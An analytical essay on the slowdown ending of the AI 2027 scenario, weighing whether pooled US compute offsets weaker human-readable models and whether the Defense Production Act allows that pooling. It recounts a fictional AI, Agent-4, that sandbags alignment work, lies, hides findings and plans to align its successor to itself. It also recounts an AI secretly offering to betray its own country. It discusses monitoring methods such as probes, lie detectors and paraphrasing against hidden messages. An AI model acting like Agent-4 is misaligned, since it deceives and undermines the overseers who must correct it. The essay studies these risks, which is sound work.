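# Pooling US compute to offset the weaker Safer models in AI 2027

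## The scenario up to the decision to slow down

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is a forecast of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years, written as a month-by-month story. In one of its two endings, the leading American AI company finds that its best model is working against it, shuts the model down, and builds a safer but weaker one whose reasoning people can follow. The new model is worse at research, so the company loses its lead over China. It stays in the race because the US government gives it most of its American competitors' computing power, which makes up for the weaker model.

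Five people wrote the scenario and published it on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, worked on the forecast with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material in a livelier style. The group has since annotated the website version, and the PDF edition (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) prints the footnotes beside the text. The group worked forward from the present, asking at each step what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

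The AI Futures Project first wrote the race ending, as the course of events that seemed most plausible to the group. It then returned to October 2027 and asked what would most likely leave humans in control from that same starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore a forecast that assumes things turn out tolerably well, so the fact that pooled compute is enough in the story is weak evidence that it would be enough in practice. The ending is also not a recommendation. The group prefers slowing down to racing, but it does not endorse many of the actions in either branch, and it considers the slowdown branch optimistic about the technical side of making AI safe.

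When AI 2027 was published, the group considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The latest forecast, from November 10, 2026, is close to the original scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance to AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. They would like to see an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement,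 which is very different from one American company continuing to race with its rivals' chips.

### Compute and the progress multiplier

Compute means computing power from chips suited to AI. Its smallest unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication, and OpenAI needed about 2 × 10²⁵ of them to train GPT-4. Because chips differ in power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, converts them all into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the processing performance of one Nvidia H100. A chip with twice that performance counts as two. Processing performance matters most directly for training a model, but Dean also considers it a good proxy for the capacity to run one. In the scenario's late 2025, the leading company's datacenters amount to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Each side's share of the world total matters more in what follows than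 the absolute number.

AI 2027 measures research speed with the AI R&D progress multiplier, or progress multiplier for short. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without AI. Algorithmic progress here means finding methods that produce a more capable model with the same compute, or an equally capable model with less.

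The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, so it is far lower than the raw amount of AI labor. In the scenario's March 2027, the leading company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its multiplier is only 4. The multiplier excludes growth in compute, which drives about half of ordinary AI progress and which AI does not yet accelerate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about 5.5 times as fast, because half of it speeds up tenfold and the other half continues at its usual pace (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5).

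The multiplier is also relative to each company's own speed without AI. Two companies with the same multiplier therefore move equally fast only if they would have moved equally fast without AI, and a company short of compute for experiments would presumably have been slower. A high multiplier cannot last indefinitely. If ordinary research would have reached hard limits after five to ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

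### The position in August 2027

The leading American company is OpenBrain, which the group invented to avoid singling out a real firm. Its competitors begin three to nine months behind. Having a single clear leader is a simplification, since the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several American companies were contending for the lead by early 2026.

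DeepCent, also fictional, is the leading Chinese developer. In mid-2026 of the story, it is about six months behind OpenBrain, and the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research into a collective led by DeepCent. (In reality, this merger had not happened by August 2026, as far as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) could establish.) In February 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever has them can run it.

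| August 2027 in the story | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | 20% | 10% |
| Share held by all companies in the country | 70% | 10% |
| Progress multiplier | 25x | 10x |
| Distance behind the leader | – | two months |

America has seven times China's compute, but OpenBrain has only twice DeepCent's. This is because DeepCent controls almost all of China's compute, while OpenBrain's American competitors control half of the world's compute. The White House therefore has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the trailing companies' datacenters.

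DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, yet it is two months behind in both August and October. These figures are less inconsistent than they appear, because "half the pace" compares the two companies on the same day, and OpenBrain is accelerating. Whether the gap grows in months depends on how fast DeepCent moves now compared with how fast OpenBrain moved when it had the same capability. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, and DeepCent's is 10 in August. DeepCent is thus following OpenBrain's path about two months later at something like OpenBrain's old speed, perhaps a little slower because it has less compute, so it does not catch up or fall much further behind.

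OpenBrain's research multiplier rose from 10 to 25 between June and August, so its two-month lead represents between 20 and 50 months of algorithmic progress at the unaided human rate. DeepCent can no longer easily close that gap by stealing, because US wiretaps have caught the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain. From this point, DeepCent has to train its own models.

### The case against Agent-4

In September OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed. The multiplier reaches about 50, limited by a shortage of compute for experiments. Agent-4 reasons in long lists of numbers instead of written English, so neither OpenBrain's staff nor Agent-3, the older model assigned to oversee it, can read its reasoning.

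Readers of AI 2027 know that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain wrote down for it. This happened because OpenBrain's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 pursues research success and its own influence, and treats the company's rules as constraints to work around. It quietly holds back the alignment research that might expose it, and plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

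OpenBrain's researchers have only indirect signs of this. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was using some of its effort to do the work badly. The researchers also have probes, which are trained to recognize kinds of thought from a model's internal activity, and these keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Alignment research requires Agent-4 to think about these topics, but the probes also detect them during unrelated work. Finally, models that the researchers misaligned on purpose stayed misaligned through training without the usual tests revealing it, so Agent-4's good test results are weak evidence that it is aligned.

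The less worried staff reply, fairly, that probes and adversarial tests both raise false alarms, and that the experiments with deliberately misaligned models show only that OpenBrain would not notice a scheming model, not that it has one. They also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could surely do little harm inside secure datacenters with Agent-3 checking every line of code. This last argument is the weakest, because Agent-4 is much more capable than Agent-3 and runs the company's cybersecurity. Still, the evidence that leads to the slowdown is circumstantial, and OpenBrain is lucky to have it. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it very plausible that scheming of this sort would go undetected.

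### The vote

The safety team proposes to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a new system that is transparent even if less capable. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, which also worries about how much power the company now has, sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives to manage OpenBrain.

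The concerned researchers tell the committee that years of progress are passing in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive, while slowing down would clearly sacrifice America's lead. They see two ways to avoid that, sabotaging the Chinese project (probably with military strikes) or negotiating a last-minute treaty, but both seem extreme and unlikely. The CEO suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

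Neither side in this debate mentions the trailing companies' compute, although the White House has had a plan for it since August. The committee is choosing as if OpenBrain could slow down only by giving up some of its existing lead.

The choice is hard because OpenBrain's lead is short. If OpenBrain stopped all research and DeepCent kept following its path at roughly OpenBrain's old speed, DeepCent would draw level in about two months. A partial slowdown would use up the lead less quickly, but the researchers are asking for a good deal of time to find out what is wrong with Agent-4 and to design and train a replacement, with weaker models doing most of the work. This would use up a moderate part of a one-year lead. With only two months, the committee has to weigh a possible takeover if OpenBrain continues against the very probable loss of its lead if it slows down, and a mistake either way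 could be permanent.

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, partly because of public pressure and the members' own fears. In the race ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way, accepts some quick fixes and keeps using Agent-4, so two members' votes separate the two endings. After the vote to slow down, Agent-4 is shut down only once there is further evidence. The first model to replace it speeds up research only 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4.

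Pooling has to make up for that loss. To judge whether it can, we need to know how large a lead over DeepCent, in months and in compute, OpenBrain needs to offset the weaker models, and how long it can keep using them while DeepCent puts no such limit on itself. We also need to know how sensitive the answers are to the numbers, most of which are guesses about machines that did not yet exist.

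## How the lead is lost and regained in the story

OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent in October 2027, level with it in December, and narrowly ahead again by February 2028. The table lists the AI Futures Project's figures for each side. Safer-1 to Safer-4 are the models OpenBrain builds in place of Agent-4, and DeepCent-1 and DeepCent-2 are their Chinese rivals.

| Month | OpenBrain's model | Progress multiplier | DeepCent's model | Progress multiplier | Share of world compute (OpenBrain / DeepCent) |
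|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2027 | Agent-4 | 70x | unnamed, two months behind | – | 20% / 10% |
| Late October | Safer-1 | 20x | unnamed | – | 20% / 10% |
| November | Safer-1 | – | unnamed, catching up | – | 50% / 10% |
| December | Safer-1 | – | unnamed, about equal | – | 50% / 10% |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | about 70x | DeepCent-1 | – | – |
| February | Safer-3 | 200x | DeepCent-1 | 150x | – |
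| April | Safer-4 | – | unnamed, close behind | – | – |
| June and July | Safer-4 | – | DeepCent-2 | – | – |

A dash means the story gives no figure. The 70x for January is inferred from a footnote that describes Safer-2 as roughly matching Agent-4 as it was in October.

### Replacing Agent-4

After the vote, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running for a time but locks the memory bank that its half a million copies share. The copies then have to write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read every message. Many copies have to keep up old lies without being able to agree on a story. The weaker models find these lies, and the alignment team uses the lies to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Until then, according to the AI Futures Project, only about ten people on the secret project had worked for at least a year on aligning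 superhuman systems.

The enlarged team takes saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about its past research. They all answer that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict one another when the researchers press them on details. Using the lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly learned how to interpret the inner workings of AI models and has hidden this from OpenBrain, because it wanted to use the knowledge to align the next model to itself. This convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down and restart older models such as Agent-3.

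The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in written English, as the AIs of 2025 did. OpenBrain avoids training this written reasoning (the "chain of thought") to look nice, because the model could then learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while planning something else. OpenBrain builds Safer-1 on Agent-2's pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its general knowledge, and removes the unreadable internal memory that Agent-3 and Agent-4 used.

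The AI Futures Project calls this memory neuralese. A model that reasons in text can pass the results of its last layers back to its first layers only by writing a token (a word or part of a word). If the model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, each one carries about 17 bits of information, roughly as much as a single number inside the model. With neuralese, the model passes back a list of several thousand numbers, which may carry over 1,000 times as much information. Its long-term memory consists of similar lists. Without neuralese, Safer-1 is more like a person with no short-term memory, who has to write everything down to keep track of a problem.

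OpenBrain also uses other software to reword Safer-1's reasoning as it goes, which makes it difficult to hide messages in the choice of words. On large tasks, one copy makes the plan, another explains it and a third carries it out. One weakness is that Agent-4 helps to train Safer-1, because research has become too fast for people to do alone. Safer-1 is also still misaligned, since its training environment is largely the same as Agent-4's. But people can read Safer-1's reasoning, unlike Agent-4's, so they would soon notice any substantial plotting.

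### The 3.5-fold penalty

Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70x, while Safer-1 has only just reached 20x. The capability penalty, the research speed OpenBrain loses by using a Safer model instead of Agent-4, is therefore 3.5-fold at first. A month of research produces 70 months of ordinary algorithmic progress at 70x but only 20 months at 20x, so OpenBrain gives up a little over four years of progress for every month it works at Safer-1's initial speed. Overall progress, which also depends on growth in compute, falls by almost the same factor, from 35.5 times the ordinary rate to 10.5 times.

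Much of this loss has little to do with readable reasoning. Without Agent-4, OpenBrain's obvious fallback was Agent-3, which had given it a multiplier of 25 in August. Falling back from 70x to 25x would have reduced the multiplier by a factor of 2.8, and going from 25x to Safer-1's 20x reduces it by only a further factor of 1.25. The second factor probably understates the loss from readable reasoning, because Safer-1 benefits from research done since August. Even so, by the story's numbers, OpenBrain would have lost most of its speed with any replacement no better than its August model.

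The AI Futures Project assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments severely limits research, so to get much beyond 25x an AI has to be substantially better than the best humans at choosing experiments and learning from them. Agent-4 is well past 25x and Safer-1 is just short of it. If the assumption is right, OpenBrain mainly gives up superhuman judgment about which experiments to run. Running more experiments might partly make up for this loss, which is why compute is a natural remedy. However, the group calls its multipliers "highly uncertain estimates", and the 3.5 is a ratio of two of them.

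A penalty of this size looks too high for models that already reason in text. The AI Futures Project believed in 2025 that no leading company had yet put neuralese into its best models, because the gains were small compared with the loss of training efficiency, and it forecast that this would change by April 2027. Models without neuralese have less to give up. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow. They then trained it to include more information about its final answer in its reasoning. This restored 56% of the lost quality on difficult science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, and restored 24% on competition mathematics while keeping 73%. The model's performance on mathematics and general knowledge tasks stayed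 the same or improved, so the main drawback was somewhat longer reasoning. However, the damage was slight to begin with (the score on the science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4), and repairing it is much easier than making a model like Agent-4 think in English.

The penalty may grow as models learn to reason more without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes one of the institute's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.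 If this ability grows with better pretraining, removing neuralese would not be enough to make a strong model readable, and OpenBrain would have good reason to go back to Agent-2's older pretraining as well. A 3.5-fold penalty is easier to believe if OpenBrain does both, especially when the model it gives up is its newest.

### From parity to the deal

By November, OpenBrain has spent a month training a model that is worse than the one it had in September, while DeepCent has kept developing its own AI. The President then arranges for the trailing American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The extra compute comes too late to save OpenBrain's existing lead. In December, the two companies have AIs of similar capability, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute.

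China's leaders expect to lose from this position. Brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms, but AIs now do all the AI research in both countries. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the US refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and a regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two governments agree on nothing, because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither is convinced that inspections could stop the other from cheating. The US tightens its chip export controls instead.

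In January OpenBrain has Safer-2. To make it, the researchers trained many models, read their reasoning to see which goals each had learned, and adjusted the training until the goals matched the ones OpenBrain had written down. Safer-2 has a similar design to Safer-1, so people can still read its reasoning, but it performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October. In the story, then, OpenBrain takes about three months to get back to Agent-4's level with a model whose reasoning people can read.

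DeepCent does not have those three months. It knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that DeepCent-1 has the same problem, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. China's government orders it to use an alignment method that seems quick and does not significantly reduce performance. The method fails, as DeepCent-2 later admits in secret.

Safer-3 follows in February, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent-1's 150. OpenBrain's multiplier nearly triples in a month, as it returns to an architecture like Agent-4's. Humans can no longer read Safer-3's reasoning directly and rely on Safer-2 to read it. OpenBrain therefore accepts the disadvantage of a human-readable model for only about three months, and it regains the lead with the model that drops this restriction.

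The lead is also small. If both companies would work equally fast without AI, DeepCent needs four weeks in February to make the progress OpenBrain makes in three. OpenBrain's extra compute probably makes the actual difference larger.

Safer-3 sets out the options for the President. America could hold its AIs back and let China overtake it, race as hard as possible, or make a deal that gives both sides more time. The President chooses to race. By April, Safer-3 has designed Safer-4, which is far more capable than the best humans in every field, and almost half a million copies of Safer-4 are doing AI research at 40 times human speed. AIs wrote most of the tests and arguments for its safety, and some of the human researchers beg for more time to check them. Half the world's compute has put OpenBrain back in the lead, but DeepCent is so close behind that OpenBrain goes on without stopping to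 check its most dangerous model.

By June DeepCent also has a superhuman model, DeepCent-2, and it and Safer-4 are in effect steering the negotiations between their countries. In July DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it does not care about China and asks what it would get for betraying it. OpenBrain's lead has made Safer-4's side stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Publicly, the deal that ends the race between OpenBrain and DeepCent is a peace treaty, under which both countries replace their AI chips with new ones that run only a jointly designed AI built to enforce the terms.

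### The part played by cyberattacks

In the story, OpenBrain recovers mainly because of its compute, but American cyberattacks also cut DeepCent's pace by about 25% in December and 40% in February. At 25%, DeepCent needs four weeks to do three weeks' work, and at 40% it needs five. Hacking alone has this large effect, although opponents of a slowdown had expected sabotage to require military strikes.

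Some of this effect comes from the threat of attack. According to the AI Futures Project, DeepCent has to test its datasets repeatedly in case someone has tampered with them, and the 40% includes the time China spends on better defenses. DeepCent has also moved all its work into a single secure zone. This makes it harder to break into, but a successful attack could do more damage, so the company has to be more careful. By February, the most promising American targets are the supply of new chips, the power supply and the few humans involved, all of which are outside the zone's own network. China also attacks OpenBrain, with less success.

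How much of OpenBrain's February lead comes from these attacks depends on whether DeepCent-1's 150x multiplier already includes the 40% slowdown from sabotage. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, gives multipliers that do include the effect of sabotage, such as a multiplier of 25 that would have been 27.78 without a 10% slowdown. If the 150x works the same way, DeepCent would have reached 250x without the attacks, which is more than Safer-3's 200x. OpenBrain would then have the higher multiplier only because of sabotage, although it might still have moved faster without it because of its compute. If the 40% slowdown instead comes on top of the 150x, DeepCent's real speed in February is only 90x, and sabotage turns OpenBrain's narrow lead in speed into one of more than two to one.

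The figures have weak support. They resemble the ones Dean gives for the race ending, where American attacks slow DeepCent by 10% in August and 40% in December, while Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by 3% and then 5%. To support those, Dean cites a poll of about ten participants in an AI security workshop. They estimated how much better at hacking America's AI would need to be for sabotage to add a month to America's lead within three months, which is a slowdown of about a third. Hacking ability was measured by the length of the tasks an AI completes half the time, where length is how long a top five-person team would need. On average, the participants said America's AI would have to handle tasks about 23 times as long as China's could.

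In the race ending, OpenBrain has that kind of advantage. By December its AI can handle 200,000-hour tasks and DeepCent's can handle 4,000-hour tasks, a ratio of 50 to 1. In the slowdown ending, the two sides are about equal in December, and OpenBrain is only slightly ahead in February. In Dean's figures, a model with a multiplier of 200 can handle 4,000-hour tasks, and interpolating between his data points gives about 2,900 hours for a multiplier of 150. The American advantage is then about 1.4 to 1, far below what the poll participants thought necessary for a slowdown smaller than 40%.

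Some arguments support the higher figure. With five times the compute, OpenBrain can run many more hacking agents, and in the story it deploys hundreds of thousands of them. Because DeepCent is concentrated in one place, disruptions to its power or chip supply also do more damage. These points may justify a substantial slowdown, but 40% still seems high between two AIs that are nearly equal. The effects of compute and sabotage are also difficult to separate, since pooling probably supplies the compute for some of the hacking.

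### DeepCent's missing multiplier

DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 in August and 150 in February, and the slowdown ending gives no figure for the months between. It also gives no December figure for OpenBrain, so the claim that the two were level then isn't supported by a multiplier for either company. The ending gives no multipliers after February and doesn't specify how many months separate Safer-4 from its rival.

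We can estimate the missing values by assuming that DeepCent's multiplier grew at a constant rate. It has to rise 15-fold in six months, so it would be about 25 in October and 60 in December. The October estimate fits the rest of the story well, since DeepCent is then two months behind OpenBrain, whose multiplier was 25 in August. The race ending suggests a similar value for December. In that ending DeepCent is three months behind in November, and if the gap were the same a month later, its multiplier would match OpenBrain's in September, which was about 50.

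Dean, however, puts DeepCent at 200x in December in the race ending, which is three or four times as high. The two endings are identical until October, after which DeepCent suffers less sabotage in the slowdown ending (25% in December instead of 40%). It should therefore be doing at least as well there, yet two months later it has only reached 150x. Stolen secrets do not explain the difference, because the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain is gone by August in both endings. The US tightens export controls in December, but they would have had little time to affect DeepCent by then.

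The lower estimates fit the slowdown ending much better, and Dean's 200x may be a rough number that nobody reconciled with the story. At 50x or 60x in December, DeepCent is close enough for Safer-1, which has been improving for two months with extra compute, to catch up. At 200x, DeepCent would be far ahead even of Safer-2, which OpenBrain does not have until January, and Safer-3 would only match DeepCent's December level in February.

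## Taking over the trailing companies' compute

The President transfers the trailing American companies' compute to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. In the story, the companies agree. Without their agreement, the government probably could not use the Act to make them hand over their datacenters, though it might make them let OpenBrain use a lot of their computing power at market prices.

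### The August plan and the November deal

*AI 2027* says in a footnote that the White House's August plan to take the datacenters would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. It suggests that the government could secure their cooperation by bringing them into the project.

This is roughly what happens in November. The trailing companies have been in a weak position since July, when their best models were only approaching the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They asked for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the President was already on OpenBrain's side. Their leaders now want to keep what power they have, and they are less confident in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is. They negotiate with the President and agree to support a "soft nationalization", in which the government takes control of their AI work without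 formally becoming the owner.

The President then uses the Act to effectively shut down the top five trailing companies' artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies accept token payments instead of holding out for enormous sums, and they don't sue. In return, their leaders and much of their staff join OpenBrain. Another 20% of the world's compute is in America but is too hard to gather and secure.

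The merged leadership includes an enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly use an AI to plot against the others.

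The deal also stops OpenBrain's American competitors from overtaking it. The committee's decision to slow down binds only OpenBrain, while these competitors hold half the world's compute and could build their own versions of Agent-4. They are further behind than DeepCent, so this danger is less urgent, but a long slowdown would eventually have given one of them the lead.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

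The relevant powers are in Title I of the Defense Production Act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the power to put the government's orders ahead of other customers' from the much broader powers to make companies accept contracts and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities".

The government regularly uses priority orders for defense purchases, including software and IT services, and their legality is well established. OpenBrain's late 2026 contract with the Defense Department carries a DX rating, the highest priority under the Act, and a contractor with a rated order passes the rating on to its suppliers. OpenBrain could therefore order the computing power it needs for that contract from a cloud company, which would have to fill that order first.

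Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, however, the regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Under these default rules, OpenBrain would have to pay normal prices, and a company that uses all its chips for its own models could say that it does not sell computing power.

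The allocation power would fit the story better. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. The Act's definition of facilities covers most kinds of buildings, so it probably covers datacenters. But the government has hardly used this power since then, as James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented. Courts are also skeptical when the government claims vast powers from ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court recently applied that principle to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government could reply that Congress plainly meant the Act to let presidents direct the economy. That argument is good for rationing scarce chips but weaker for closing five companies' main projects to help a sixth.

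The August plan to take the datacenters outright would need a law other than the Defense Production Act to transfer ownership. The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because OpenBrain only needs to use the chips.

| Step in the story | Basis in the Act if the companies refuse |
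|---|---|
| Serving OpenBrain before other customers | Strong for companies that sell computing power, at their usual prices |
| Giving OpenBrain most of a company's capacity | Possible under the allocation power, but largely untested |
| Transferring ownership of datacenters | None since 1953 |
| Closing the AGI projects | No express power, although a project that lost most of its compute would stop anyway |
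| Paying only a token amount | None, since the Constitution requires just compensation for taking property |
| Merging staff and leaders into OpenBrain | None |

The Act is still useful if the companies consent. Section 708 gives competitors a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate through voluntary agreements supervised by the government. Section 707 protects a company from damages for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This would help a cloud company that had to break contracts with other customers to free up its chips. The President in the story therefore has good reason to issue a formal order even after everyone has agreed.

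Most of the Act's provisions are temporary, and these lapsed in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* identifies the loss of the priority system as the part of the lapse likely to affect government contractors most widely. The legal protection for companies that comply is one of the few permanent provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

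As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, but only until December 11, a date Congress set in a stopgap law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a pending bill would amend the Act and renew it for five years. The renewal would cover November 2027, when the President would need the Act's main powers. If Congress keeps passing short extensions instead, those powers might have lapsed by then.

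### The threat against Anthropic

The Biden administration applied the Act to AI only to make companies report on their training and safety tests, under an order since rescinded. In February 2026, the government came close to using Title I against an AI company. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Officials threatened to invoke the Act or declare the company a supply chain risk if it refused, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

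The legal question was whether Claude without those restrictions was the same product on different terms or a new one. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government. An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the order might have violated Anthropic's freedom of speech.

By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat, Lawfare reported, so no court had to rule on it. The President banned Claude from government systems, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Anthropic promised to challenge any such designation in court. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) wrote that the original threat was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history.

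Taking compute would be legally simpler than changing Claude, since computing power is an existing product and supplying it expresses no opinion. But the government would be asking for far more, because the companies in AI 2027 lose their whole AI projects, while Anthropic had one military contract at stake. Baker argues that the government can get a company's agreement just by having such a power available, and other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. However, Anthropic did not give in within three days, and the President in AI 2027 needs all five companies to agree within about a month.

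Proposals in 2026 for more government control have stopped well short of a merger. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that senior officials discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving the government shares voluntarily. A stake would give the government some influence over a company, but it would not move any chips to a competitor. Meanwhile, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate defense panel has tried to restrict the Pentagon's direct investments in private companies and create a board to oversee them.

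### What the companies would ask for

The token payments are the least plausible part of the deal. China's main AI site has 5 million H100-equivalents in August 2027, which is 60% of the country's compute, so China has about 8.3 million. Since that is 10% of the world's compute, the extra 30% that OpenBrain receives is about 25 million. In late 2025 OpenBrain had spent $100 billion on 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or $40,000 each. At that price, the transferred compute would cost $1 trillion, about as much as OpenBrain was worth at the start of 2026.

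Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, so replacing them might cost half that or less. But compute would be extremely scarce by late 2027, which would raise its price. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so an estimate of several hundred billion dollars is reasonable. The government has no comparable sum available under the Act. For example, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries across the country.

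The companies' leaders could accept a token payment because they would get seats in the new project, but their shareholders would get no seats. Several of the real companies in this position, such as Alphabet, have public shareholders and are worth more than a trillion dollars. A chief executive who gave up most of such a company's AI chips almost for free and personally received a share of power over superhuman AI would have an obvious conflict of interest. The AI Futures Project makes the deal legally possible by assuming that the leaders cooperate and don't sue, but shareholders, lenders and customers still could.

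Better deals are possible. OpenBrain could pay with its own shares, giving the sellers' investors part of the profits from the merged project. It could also lease the chips, so that the other companies kept their datacenters and earned rent. A lease would fit the priority power much better than a sale and would be easier to reverse if the merger went badly. Boards of directors would be much more likely to approve either deal, and OpenBrain would get the same computing power.

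There is some evidence that real companies would accept government restraint. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown and bind every company at once. By September, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But the labs were asking for equal treatment, and they might well fight a slowdown that closes their projects and gives their chips to a competitor.

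The competitors' weak position in the story makes agreement more likely. OpenBrain's cheap public model is already far better than anything they sell, and the leaked memo about Agent-4 has frightened the public and Congress. But each company has a reason to hold out, because the last to agree could demand the most.

### How long a lawsuit would take

A company that objected would probably obey the order under protest, because the Act carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days. A month's delay would push the transfer back to December, when DeepCent has already caught up.

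The closest precedent suggests that the government could also gain time. On April 8, 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, relying on his presidential powers instead of the Act. A federal judge ruled against him three weeks later, but a higher court suspended the ruling, so the government kept the mills until it lost in the Supreme Court on June 2. The seizure lasted 55 days, about as long as OpenBrain's lead.

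OpenBrain could therefore have the compute during the months it needs it most, even if the government eventually lost in court. That depends largely on whether the first judges to hear the case let the transfer go ahead while the case continues. This is a poor basis for a slowdown, because OpenBrain has to decide whether to give up Agent-4 before it knows how they will rule. In the story, it votes to slow down in October and gets the compute only in November, so it takes this risk without first securing anyone's consent.

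### One project or several

Even if the government could pool the compute, putting all of it in one project might be unwise. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examined the question for the research group Forethought in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* A single project would end the race between Western companies, and it could use resources more efficiently and give spies and hackers fewer targets. But it would also concentrate power, and it might reduce innovation and lose some of the extra speed to bureaucracy.

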